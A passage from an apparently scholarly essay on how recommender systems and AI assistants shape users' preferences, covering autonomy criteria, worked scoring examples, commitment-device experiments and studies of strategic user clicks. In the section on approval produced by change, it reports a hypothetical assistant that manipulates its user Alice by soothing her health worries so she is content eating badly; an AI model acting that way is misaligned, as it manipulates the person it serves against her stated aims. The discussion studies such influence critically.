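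Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, reach similar conditions by asking how people want their preferences to change. They call for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI changes preferences. It would cover both preferences about which preferences to have and "preference-change preferences", which concern how preferences form. Ana might want to love lectures but object to being made to love them through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that hidden influence of this kind violates autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. His account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

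They also draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Another test is whose interests the influence serves. "Sludge" is design that works against users, for example by making it slow or complicated to do what is good for them.

Kanwal and Tran propose the most recent list of conditions. They want AI systems to keep the development of people's values coherent, endorsed on reflection, epistemically grounded and protected from manipulation, and to leave people empowered when the future is uncertain. Franklin and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such lists. Many theories define a person's real interests by what she would want after calm, informed reflection, but a preference for calm reflection is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of their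 lives reveal their true preferences, and they may not want a system to require their tastes to be coherent.

### A taste for history lectures

One part of a change can meet these conditions while another does not. Suppose Ana opens a new account in January, asks for history lectures and watches them every evening. By the end of March she enjoys them. The recommender maximizes watch time, and she stays longest for videos about lost civilizations, many of them based on bad archaeology. It therefore shows her more of these, and by the end of June she prefers them to ordinary history.

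| Condition | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| She directed the change | Yes, she asked for lectures and chose to watch them | Only in part, since she never asked for this kind |
| She could slow, stop or redirect it | Yes, by using her old account | Yes, but only if she noticed it |
| She understands why her taste changed | Roughly | Probably not |
| The influence served her aims | Yes, though it also served the platform | It mainly served the platform |

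Her request covers the first three months fairly well. After that she is closer to Finley, even though she can truthfully say that she set out to train her feed and succeeded. A platform that checked her consent only once, in January, would miss this change.

The second half is harder to judge than the table makes it look. Like Callard's music student, Ana can't name in advance everything she will come to value. The same watch-time rule could instead have led her from popular history to demanding university courses. She wouldn't have asked for those, noticed the shift or understood its cause, and the platform would have profited in the same way. Most people would still welcome this change but worry about her shift to lost civilizations. They seem to judge the two changes differently because of what she came to like, which Ammann hoped to leave out of the judgment.

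Kanwal and Tran's epistemic condition helps here, because the bad archaeology probably changed Ana's tastes by giving her false beliefs about the past. If she learned that the evidence was poor, she might lose interest. The condition works less well for tastes that don't depend on beliefs, such as a preference for one kind of dance video over another.

### Approval that the change itself produces

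Asking Ana in June whether she is glad is a risky way to settle the matter, because the influence that her approval is supposed to justify may also have produced it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the assistant's influence produced that satisfaction.

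Pettigrew explains why being sincerely glad of a choice afterwards can't justify it, even when nobody has manipulated the chooser. In one example, a reader is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. She knows she will get so caught up in whichever she picks that she will be glad she chose it, and equally glad either way. Her later gladness can't decide between them, so she should go by her strong current preference for the romance. In another example, the reader has no preference beforehand between a bleak book and a frothy one. If she read the bleak book, she would rate it low but rate the frothy one even lower, so she would be glad of her choice. She would still be worse off than if she had picked the frothy book and enjoyed it.

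The same mistake is easy to make with a feed. If Ana would be glad of either lectures or gossip after a year of watching them, a survey at the end of the year would show success in both cases. Kanwal and Tran also cite psychological research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People who steer toward a taste they don't yet have are often in that position, so some of their later approval may come from having made the choice.

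Neither ParetoUD nor Ammann's account relies on later approval alone. ParetoUD also takes into account the preferences of the selves who didn't change, and Ammann considers how the change came about. The condition of reflective endorsement is more at risk of doing so, since someone has to decide when the user reflects. Asking a user like Ana both before and after the change would identify a case like Alice's, because the original Alice would have been horrified, but it would miss an ideal that the user had learned from a feed before she was first asked.

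Some preferences raise this problem without any manipulator. People form adaptive preferences to fit limited options, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work or family. Pettigrew shows that someone who decides by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves should sometimes adapt in this way. Suppose she lives in an oppressive society and can either campaign for reform or train herself to value the oppression. She rates society at 1 now and at 2 after the modest reforms she could achieve. If all her selves get equal weight, she should train herself to value the oppression if her future self would then rate the unreformed society above 4. Pettigrew calls this result monstrous in many cases. He says one could give no weight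 to selves with impermissible values, but milder cases of selling out would remain, which is partly why he turns to closeness.

Checking the process doesn't fully solve this either. A woman whose family won't let her work might use her feed to help her stop wanting a career. She starts the change herself, understands it, can stop it and will probably be glad of it. The problem is her circumstances, which no setting in the app can improve. Blocking the change would leave her wanting something she can't have, which isn't obviously kinder.

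### The power of the old self

Besides giving too little weight to later approval, ParetoUD gives too much to earlier disapproval. Ana asked for the lectures while she still loved gossip, but because they bore her at that stage, her boredom can be enough to rule them out. Her wish to change doesn't count, because the reward functions that ParetoUD uses can't express it.

Under ParetoUD, even selves who will never exist can veto a policy. If some policy could turn Ana into a person who hates learning, that person can block the lectures too, although she would exist only if the recommender behaved badly. Adding preference states to Θ can remove policies from the permitted set but never add any, so a more realistic model of a person, which needs more preference states, brings ParetoUD closer to forbidding every policy.

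A defender of the veto can accept some of these drawbacks because the veto guarantees that no self ends up worse off, by its own standards, than if the system hadn't existed. The drawbacks may be worth accepting for a system that could change people's politics, but they seem large when only a taste in evening videos is at stake.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly, which would also soften the veto. The original Ana could then accept the dull lectures because she values becoming someone who enjoys them, and the Ana who had come to love lectures would accept them anyway. Unambiguous desirability would then allow more of the changes that users want than of those that merely happen to them, which is closer to what a steering user needs. But if Ana could also lose interest in the whole project, that reachable self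 would still have a veto.

Designers could go further and use a test like Ammann's to decide which selves can veto a change. They would ignore the version of Ana who hates learning if only manipulation could produce her. This would remove the strangest vetoes, but someone would have to decide which influence is legitimate, a decision ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

### What a recommender can know about the process

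To apply Ammann's test, a recommender would need data on whether Ana meant to start the change, understands it and feels able to stop. Its log contains none of this directly. Ana may not know the answers herself, since many users can't tell which of their actions changed their feeds. The test could favor people who are good at explaining themselves to software.

Much of the process, however, takes place inside the system, where an auditor can examine it without knowing what users think. The auditor can check whether a reset button works, how many steps it takes to leave a chosen program, and whether the ranking rewards watch time over the user's stated aim. Sunstein has proposed regular "sludge audits" along these lines, and Franklin and colleagues add that such audits should remove mechanisms that conflict with people's preferences about how their preferences change.

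Franklin and colleagues also propose a rough causal framework in which preferences depend on the environment in which people choose, what they do, and what they are able to do, since people tend to prefer activities they find easier. Ana might come to like lectures because they are all she sees, because she has watched so many, or because she has learned to follow a long argument. The last looks most like education, and a platform could test for it by checking whether she now understands lectures she couldn't follow before. Franklin and colleagues don't specify how strong each influence is, and measuring that is part of the research they call for.

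The freedom to stop is the easiest of Ammann's conditions to build into an app, but people sometimes want to give it up. A reader of her posts compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable without being legitimate if the person would endorse it both now and later. Ammann understood the appeal of this view and conceded that her test would rule out some good changes, even a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thought that giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

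Pettigrew discusses a harder case from Parfit. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Only his wife, Anna, can void it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later he has become bourgeois and asks her to void it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, because the older Pyotr is in an important sense no longer the man she made the promise to. If Parfit is right, a recommender could sometimes be right to ignore a user who tells it to stop a change they requested earlier. But Anna knew the young Pyotr well and had nothing to gain from refusing, whereas a platform may earn more from the user before the change than after it, or the reverse.

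## When the user who asked and the user who scrolls disagree

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and has told her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. They ask whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her current autonomy.

A system that serves her present preferences would order the food. One that scores every step by her initial preferences would refuse, and would still refuse in ten years. One that follows her chosen direction would also refuse, at least tonight. One that accepts chosen changes only under certain conditions would have to check whether she can still call the arrangement off.

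When Alice gave her first instruction, she expected to disagree with it later and make the second request, so that request is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it would normally be. It is still some evidence, because she may have recovered or found that a strict diet makes her miserable. In either case, she might use the same words as she would on a bad evening.

Ana disagrees with herself less openly. In January she asks the recommender for lectures, and one Thursday she skips a lecture and opens some gossip. Unlike Alice, she never withdraws her request. But she also never told the recommender to discount her later clicks, so it has less authority to override them.

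### Ten sessions

An invented case shows how little the usual objectives account for a user's request. Suppose Ana uses an app for ten sessions, and the recommender fills each one with short clips, lectures or a mixture. At first, she values a session of clips at 5 and a session of lectures at 1. If she has three sessions of lectures in a row, her taste changes permanently, and from the next session on she values clips at 1 and lectures at 4. Without a recommender, every session would be half clips and half lectures, and her taste would not change. Before the first session, she asks the app to help her come to prefer lectures.

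| How the ten sessions are scored | All clips | All lectures |
|---|---|---|
| By her taste in each session (real-time reward) | 50 | 31 |
| By her initial taste | 50 | 10 |
| By her final taste | 50 | 40 |
| With the two penalty terms, at equal weight | 150 | 51 |

The lectures earn 1 in each of the first three sessions and 4 in each of the other seven, for a total real-time reward of 31. The last row uses the three-part score that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022. Ana's taste would not have changed without the recommender, so both penalty terms use her old taste, and lectures score 31 + 10 + 10 = 51.

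Clips score higher than lectures in every row. Planning further ahead doesn't help lectures under real-time reward, because the lecture lover gets only 4 from each session and the clip lover gets 5. Final reward is the most favorable to lectures, since it lets the lecture lover judge the three dull sessions too, but a contented clip lover still scores higher. None of the scores depends on what Ana asked for, so they would be the same if she had asked the app to protect her from lectures.

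ParetoUD, which requires every possible self to do at least as well as she would if the system did nothing, gives a different answer. Ten mixed sessions are worth 30 to the old taste and 25 to the new one. A schedule has to be at least half clips to match the old taste's value and at least half lectures to match the new taste's, so the only permitted schedules are half clips and half lectures.

ParetoUD doesn't distinguish between these three schedules, because each scores 30 by Ana's old taste and 25 by her new one. But they affect her very differently. If every session is mixed, her taste never changes and she gets 30 units of enjoyment as she goes along. Five sessions of lectures followed by five of clips would change her taste and then give her what she no longer likes, for a total of 16. The reverse order also changes her taste, but it gives her 36. Whether she gets the change she asked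 for therefore depends on how the system breaks ties.

### Putting the request into the score

As before, a designer can make the request count by adding an extra value, w, for each session that Ana has with the new taste. There are seven such sessions if the lectures start at once, so all lectures beat all clips under real-time reward when

31 + 7w > 50

or when w is more than about 2.7. With the penalty, the condition is 51 + 7w > 150, and w has to be more than about 14.1. In other words, the penalty makes her wish about five times as expensive to grant. It would have to be worth nearly three sessions of clips to her, every session, before the recommender preferred ten sessions of lectures to ten of clips.

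These thresholds depend on how long she uses the app. Over a hundred sessions, the three dull sessions matter much less, and a w of about 1.1 is enough under real-time reward. With the penalty, w still has to be about 9.4, because two of the three judges object to every lecture.

A recommender that can mix clips and lectures would handle the penalty even worse. If w is more than about 9.1, its best schedule over ten sessions is three lectures followed by seven sessions of clips. The lectures change Ana's taste, which earns the extra value, and the clips then satisfy the two judges who still have her old taste. Ana would get the taste she asked for but then see only clips, and her enjoyment would be 1 in each of the ten sessions. A designer could avoid this by adding the extra value only for sessions in which she has the new taste and watches lectures.

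A one-off bonus for the change has the delay problem described earlier. If the recommender starts the lectures at once, it earns 31 plus the bonus. If it shows clips for seven sessions and lectures for the last three, it earns 38 plus the bonus. So if the bonus is more than 12, which is enough to make the change worthwhile here, the recommender postpones the lectures to the last three sessions, and Ana would come to love them just as the ten sessions ended.

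How much Ana enjoys her evenings and how much she wants to change are separate facts about her. She could know that lectures would give her 19 fewer units of enjoyment than clips over the ten sessions and still want the change, as people do when they take up a difficult instrument. Or she might decide, on learning this, that she would rather have the clips. We can't tell which is true from the values of 5, 1, 1 and 4. A recommender would have to ask her, or observe what she is willing to give up for the change.

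### People who bind themselves

In economics, a commitment device is an arrangement people use to restrict their own later choices. Demand for these devices is useful evidence that people expect to disagree with their later selves, because they would otherwise have little reason to want one.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60% of participants could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. When time ran out, they had to stop using that app, and most could not override the limit immediately.

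Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 78% of participants set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the feature reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The effect declined only slightly, so novelty probably doesn't explain it. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

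A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. When participants weighed this bonus against a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted to give themselves an incentive to cut down.

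Allcott and colleagues explain these results with a model in which planning and acting use different scores. When a person plans ahead, she values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps more than she would have chosen in advance, and if she knows this, she may want a limit. The participants seemed to know most of it. People in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 4%. After fitting the model to the results, the researchers estimated that use would fall by 31%, or 48 minutes a day, if people had no self-control problems.

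Calling the gap between what people plan and what they do "temptation" assumes that the plan is right. The data show the gap, but the planner could be the one making the mistake. She may forget how tired she will be in the evening, or how much she will enjoy hearing from her friends, in which case γ would measure her poor foresight. Diana's case raises the same problem, since she makes the rules when she is energetic and has to live under them when she is tired.

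Some results support the planner. Participants with limits were less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or losing sleep over them, and their actual screen time moved closer to what they called ideal. They also kept the limits for weeks, after experiencing them on many evenings. The effects on well-being are weaker evidence. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that limits raised well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The bonus raised it by 0.09, mostly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

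Take-up may also have been high partly because the researchers' surveys asked participants what limits they wanted and encouraged them to set those limits in the app. The researchers expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect, and they note in the brief that people rarely use the limits already built into phones and platforms. The brief gives the share who set limits as 89%, and the difference from 78% may be people who set limits but didn't keep them. The volunteers weren't representative of American adults, and short-form video has grown a lot since 2020.

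Many people have no such conflict. In the baseline survey, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that assumed every user wanted limits would therefore restrict many people who hadn't asked for them. Restricting a user is much better justified when she has set the limit herself.

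The experiment is good evidence that many people want to set limits on their own later behavior, and that they will accept some inconvenience to do so. It is weaker evidence about Ana's project. Someone who limits herself to thirty minutes of Instagram hasn't asked to stop liking it, and she can judge the result by her existing tastes. Ana is asking for evenings she will find dull in order to develop a new taste.

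### Enrichment and temptation

Limits on time do nothing about what a feed contains. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar distinction to the choice of items. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate pull. Both can differ from user to user. She picks the available option with the highest

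λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options include something outside the platform, such as sleeping, studying or opening another app.

The recommender's task is to maximize the total enrichment of the items she chooses. It can't do this just by recommending the most enriching items, because she may not watch them. One of the researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

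The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. In an invented example, Ana's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75. A long lecture has an enrichment of 10 and no temptation, a popular science video has 6 of each, and a gossip clip has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10. Their choice scores are 2.5, 6 and 7.75. One evening, her alternative is online gambling, with a choice score of 5.25 and no enrichment. On another evening, it is studying for an exam, with a choice score of 3.75 and an enrichment of 12.

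| The app recommends | Enrichment if she might gamble | Enrichment if she might study |
|---|---|---|
| Long lecture | 0, because she gambles | 12, because she studies |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 |
| Gossip clip | 1 | 1 |

On the first evening, the app should recommend the popular science video, which is attractive enough to keep her from gambling. On the second, it should recommend the lecture because she won't watch it. Adding the gossip clip to either recommendation would make her worse off, since she would choose it over everything else. In most models of recommendation, an extra option can't do this, because the user can ignore it.

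Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform doesn't need to plan ahead in this model. If it knows everything about the user except which outside option she will have each time, its best strategy is to recommend, in every round, the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round, allowing for the chance that she turns it down.

The platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. The researchers do this by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people think more about enrichment when they rate an item than when they pick one. A film that a user rates highly but keeps passing over probably has high enrichment and low temptation for her. The platform also has to ask users, perhaps in short surveys, how worthwhile their alternatives are.

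The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm ran for 50 rounds. The new method gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, including when it had to estimate the users' values. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, even recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because recommending by clicks kept users from choosing the less enriching alternatives.

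The method also did best in a further test that used real movie ratings from the MovieLens dataset. MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings measured pure enrichment, and they tested the method in a simulation built from their own estimates. The result shows that the method works if people roughly fit the model. It is much weaker evidence that real users would be better off, and the researchers did not test the method on a live platform.

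The method would serve Ana well if she only wanted restraint. She could keep her appetite for gossip, and the recommender would find things that she valued and would also watch. But the model treats enrichment and temptation as fixed, so a lecture that doesn't tempt her on the first evening never will. Ana wants lectures to become more tempting. A recommender using this method might show her popular science for years, because every evening it would rank something else above the lectures that could change her taste. The proof that planning ahead is unnecessary also relies on fixed values. If watching lectures made later lectures more tempting, accepting a poor evening now could lead to better ones later.

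Anwar and colleagues deny that their approach is paternalistic. They describe it as a choice of which "self" to serve, and suggest letting users choose at the start between their recommender and one based on engagement. They expect users always to choose theirs, because it serves the self that is choosing. This is probably right about someone calmly setting up an account, but it also means that the answer depends largely on when the user is asked. Someone asked at midnight, halfway through a run of clips, might choose the engagement-based recommender. Asking at the start is still reasonable, because most people make plans when they aren't acting against them, but Ana also needs a way to revise her answer.

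### Lapses and changes of mind

A rule for revising a request should make the request hard to drop on impulse but easy to drop for good reason. Four simple rules do this in different ways.

| Rule | If she has a lapse | If she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | She has to wait, and the urge may pass | She waits once and then gets her way |
| Expiry date | The request stands | She is bound until the date, but no longer |
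| Periodic confirmation | The request stands unless the question comes at that moment | She can withdraw at the next question |
| Free exit | She can end the program on impulse | She can end it at once |

Cooling-off periods have the clearest rationale. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues describe a tradeoff between commitment and flexibility. People may come to regret a limit they can't relax and eventually abandon the tool, but a limit they can lift at once hardly restrains them. A short delay can help with both problems if temptation fades quickly, because people deciding what to do in a few minutes' time choose more as they would when planning ahead.

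Suppose Ana would calmly value another half hour of clips at −2 because she has to get up early, but being able to start at once adds 5. The total is 3, so she carries on. If she has to wait five minutes and the wait removes the extra 5, the value is −2 and she puts the phone down. On an evening when she is ill in bed, she might calmly value the clips at 2, and then she would wait for them. The delay therefore stops her only on the first evening, and the app needs no information about her health. The delay fails if too much of the pull remains after the wait. If half remained after five minutes, the total on the first evening would be 0.5 and she would carry on.

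Nobody knows how long the delay should be. In the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people with limits to one of five versions of the app. Some could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The reduction of 22 minutes a day is an average over all five versions. The researchers left the comparison between versions to a separate paper, and in their 2026 brief they still describe the right amount of friction as an open question. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let users override a limit immediately.

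The same app had two other rules that would suit a steered feed. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so a participant could not loosen tonight's limit. She could also opt out of the limits permanently. The researchers included this option to keep people from leaving the study, and only about 4% used it. This is encouraging for free exit, since it suggests that people don't all leave just because they can. But these participants chose their own limits and could raise them for the following day, so they had less reason to leave than someone in her first week of dull lectures.

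Alice's assistant could follow a similar arrangement. It would refuse tonight's order, as she had asked, but let her cancel the instruction starting tomorrow. If she only wanted a burger, she would probably lose interest in canceling by the morning. If she had really changed her mind, she would lose one meal. A five-minute delay would be too short, because hunger lasts longer than that, and a month-long delay would be hard to defend to an adult who wants to choose her own dinner.

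The experiment didn't test expiry dates or periodic confirmation, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone. An expiry date protects people from requests they have forgotten making, but it must leave enough time for the change to happen. If Ana's request expired after two of the ten sessions, she would have sat through two dull lectures without acquiring the taste. Eight sessions of clips would then bring her total to 42, compared with 50 if she had never asked. Someone who doesn't know how long a taste takes to form can't choose the date well, and a platform that prefers the old feed has an incentive to suggest an early one.

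The wording of a periodic confirmation question matters a great deal. If the app asks Ana after the second session whether she is enjoying the lectures, she will say no, but she expected that when she made the request. The app should ask whether she still wants to become someone who enjoys them. After the fourth session, she will probably answer yes to both questions, but by then the lectures will have helped to produce her approval.

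When and how the platform asks the question also matters. A platform that wanted Ana back on clips could ask late in the evening, with a single button to restore her usual feed. It could test several versions and keep the one that got the most people to press the button. If Ana could choose the time in advance, such as Sunday mornings, the platform would lose most of this advantage. The question could also include her original request in her own words, since people forget why they wanted the lectures sooner than they forget being bored by them.

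The right combination depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If Ana gives up on lectures too easily, she can start again next month, so letting her leave freely after a day's delay seems enough. Some people will want a stricter commitment, and a platform could let them choose a longer delay, as long as it can't choose one for them. A request to avoid gambling videos might justify a wait of several weeks, because one bad evening could be ruinous.

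All of these rules depend on the user having calm moments in which she can judge for herself. They protect her from passing urges, but not from a slow change in what she wants when she is calm. If Alice's assistant had soothed away her worries about her health, she might wait a week before canceling her diet, confirm the decision every Sunday and mean it each time. The assistant would have talked her out of her original request without breaking any of the rules for revoking it.

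## Can a learner tell a chosen change from a lapse?

Before a recommender can apply any rule for revising Ana's request, it has to interpret what she does. If she skips a gossip clip, she may dislike it, she may enjoy such clips but not want them to fill her feed, or she may be trying to stop enjoying them. *Recommended Selves* found a similar range of explanations for a twelve-second pause. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds another by modeling people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that their preferences won't change much. Such a person skips gossip to avoid acquiring the taste that Ana wants to lose.

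The log may not distinguish a chosen change from a lapse. For example, suppose someone skips a clip whenever its total value to her is below zero, including the effects she expects it to have on her feed and her own tastes.

| Why she skips | Enjoyment now | Effect on her feed | Effect on her tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the clip | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| She is using a tactic | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
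| She is trying to stop liking such clips | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The total is the same in all three rows, so the user skips the clip each time. But the first user wants no more of these clips, the second would still like one occasionally, and the third would enjoy one but would rather not be offered it.

Ana's behavior is just as ambiguous. If she opens some gossip on a Thursday, she may have lapsed or she may have given up on lectures. Timing offers some help. If she opens gossip only after midnight and goes back to lectures the next day, that pattern suggests lapses, but it would also fit a decision to watch gossip late at night and lectures the rest of the time.

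### The music player experiment

How much this matters depends on how often people act with the recommender in mind. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategization by comparing two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way pays best at that moment. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximizes her total payoff over T recommendations:

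Σ U(Bₜ, Zₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

Here Zₜ is the item the platform recommends at step t, Bₜ is what the user does with it, and U is her payoff. If T is 1, the strategic and naive users behave identically. If T is larger, only the strategic user's behavior depends on how she thinks the algorithm works and whether she expects further recommendations, so the researchers could look for strategization by changing these two beliefs.

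On a real platform, changing the algorithm also changes what people see. Cen and colleagues avoided this by building their own music player, which played songs at random from a bank of 196 top songs from 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behavior.

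The researchers told half of the participants that the algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing new.

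The descriptions had a large effect on how often people used the like and dislike buttons. Compared with people who read nothing new, those told about likes and dislikes gave 2.9 more of them, and those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer. The averages for these two groups in the results section are 11.7 and 6.4, a ratio of about 1.8, although the ratio in the paper's abstract is 1.9. The descriptions had no clear effect on average listening time. People told that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, as they might if they were exaggerating their preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

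People who were promised recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause. They spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were giving up some enjoyment to move through more songs and give the algorithm more feedback.

Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, since telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations contained no such hint and still changed behavior, including clicks that nobody had mentioned. That is a good answer for the promise, but it is less convincing for the descriptions of the algorithm, which had about the same effect on people who expected no recommendations and so had nothing to gain. The researchers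 were surprised that the effect was not stronger among those who did expect them. Habits from real music services may explain part of this result.

Both younger and older participants behaved strategically. When promised recommendations, those under 35 responded mainly by skipping quickly, and older ones mainly by using the like and dislike buttons. People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users. This fits the theory, since frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, but the estimates are imprecise.

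### What participants said they do elsewhere

Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Cen and colleagues also asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them, and used ten separate ChatGPT sessions to classify the written answers. About 47% clearly described strategizing, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. The 47% figure is rough, with a reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the examples of strategizing in the question may have prompted some of the answers.

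The answers show that a literal reading of the data could be badly wrong. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because he loves punk and wanted similar bands. Another leaves songs she likes unmarked because she may like only one song by an artist. A third clicks "like" on YouTube videos he dislikes and "dislike" on ones he enjoys, and sometimes leaves the room with a video playing, to keep the algorithm from learning his tastes. Several people keep extra accounts or use private browsing so that a friend's search or a passing curiosity doesn't affect their recommendations.

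None of the answers the researchers quote describes an attempt to change the person's own tastes. The theory behind the experiment also excludes such attempts, because the payoff U stays fixed while behavior changes. The experiment is strong evidence that people use clicks as messages, but it can't show that anyone's preferences changed or that anyone wanted them to. Cen and colleagues also leave open whether strategizing gets people better recommendations. Surveys can also fail to identify attempts to change one's own tastes. Respondents to a questionnaire in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) report whether they have ever interacted with an item to make it show up in their future recommendations. Someone correcting her feed and someone trying to acquire a taste could both answer yes.

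### Hiding a taste to get a better feed

Strategic clicks can mislead a recommender about a user's tastes and still improve her feed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, show this with a game in which the platform commits to an algorithm before the user decides how to behave. In their example, the platform sorts films into horror and comedy and assumes that each user clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. The platform gets 1 for every click. The user gets 1 for clicking on a film she enjoys, −1 for clicking on one she doesn't, and 0 for ignoring a film.

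Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user enjoys eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the platform rules out the horror-only type, which would never click on a comedy. It concludes that she likes both genres and shows her equal amounts of each, so she enjoys and clicks on half of what she sees. If she ignores the two comedies, the platform concludes that she is a horror fan and shows her almost only horror. She then enjoys and clicks on about 80% of what she sees, which is better for both her and the platform.

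Her clicks reflect her tastes less accurately than before, but the platform's categories were too crude to make good use of accurate clicks. Cen and colleagues describe this kind of strategizing as a form of coordination, which benefits both the user and the platform if their interests are similar enough.

The platform can go wrong when it uses this data to predict the effect of changing its algorithm. Suppose it wants to show less toxic content, and many of the horror films count as toxic. Because this user never clicks on comedies, the platform may forecast that clicks will fall. But if the new algorithm makes comedy the better choice for her, she will start clicking on the comedies she had been avoiding, and clicks may rise. Cen and colleagues prove that a forecast can get the direction of the change wrong in this way. More generally, even a very small change to an algorithm can make such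 forecasts badly wrong, and a more detailed model of user behavior doesn't prevent this.

Adding a new user type to the platform's model can also backfire. The new type might match the woman's strategic clicks more closely but lead to a feed she likes less. She would then change her tactics, and the platform could get fewer clicks than it did with the cruder model.

A second user might have exactly the same tastes but ignore comedies because she wants to stop enjoying them. Her log and feed would be identical to the first user's. Their behavior would differ only if the platform improved its categories enough to offer an occasional comedy without flooding the feed. The first user would then click on the two comedies she enjoys, while the second would still ignore them.

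### Whether strategic users are rare

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), three researchers at Google, take a different view of how common this behavior is. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a paper on research challenges, they expect users mostly to pick the option they like best, perhaps with some random noise. They write that strategic behavior by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited." They give no measurement to support this judgment, which they published before the 2024 paper on the music player.

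Much of the conflict is about the word "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues use it for actions that anticipate what other agents will do. If a user trusts the recommender to act in her interests, or thinks its policy is fixed, they don't call her strategic, because they see her as planning around a feature of her environment. Their example is someone who picks a song she doesn't much like to get better ones by the same artist. The Blink-182 listener did nearly the same thing, but Cen and colleagues count him as strategizing. Boutilier and colleagues would call a user strategic if she thought the platform was pushing content regardless of her interests and acted to prevent it.

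A thumbs-up on a song the listener hated is misleading data for a system that learns from clicks, whether or not he trusted the recommender.

The researchers also disagree about how well people can plan. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to have a very limited grasp of the whole system. In the 2023 game, the user knows the algorithm perfectly, an assumption Cen and colleagues describe as strong. If real users act on half-correct theories, a platform can't interpret their clicks by working out what a perfectly informed person would have done. One man in the study by Li and colleagues talked near his phone to influence his feed, but the app may never have picked up what he said.

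### Exaggeration and impulse

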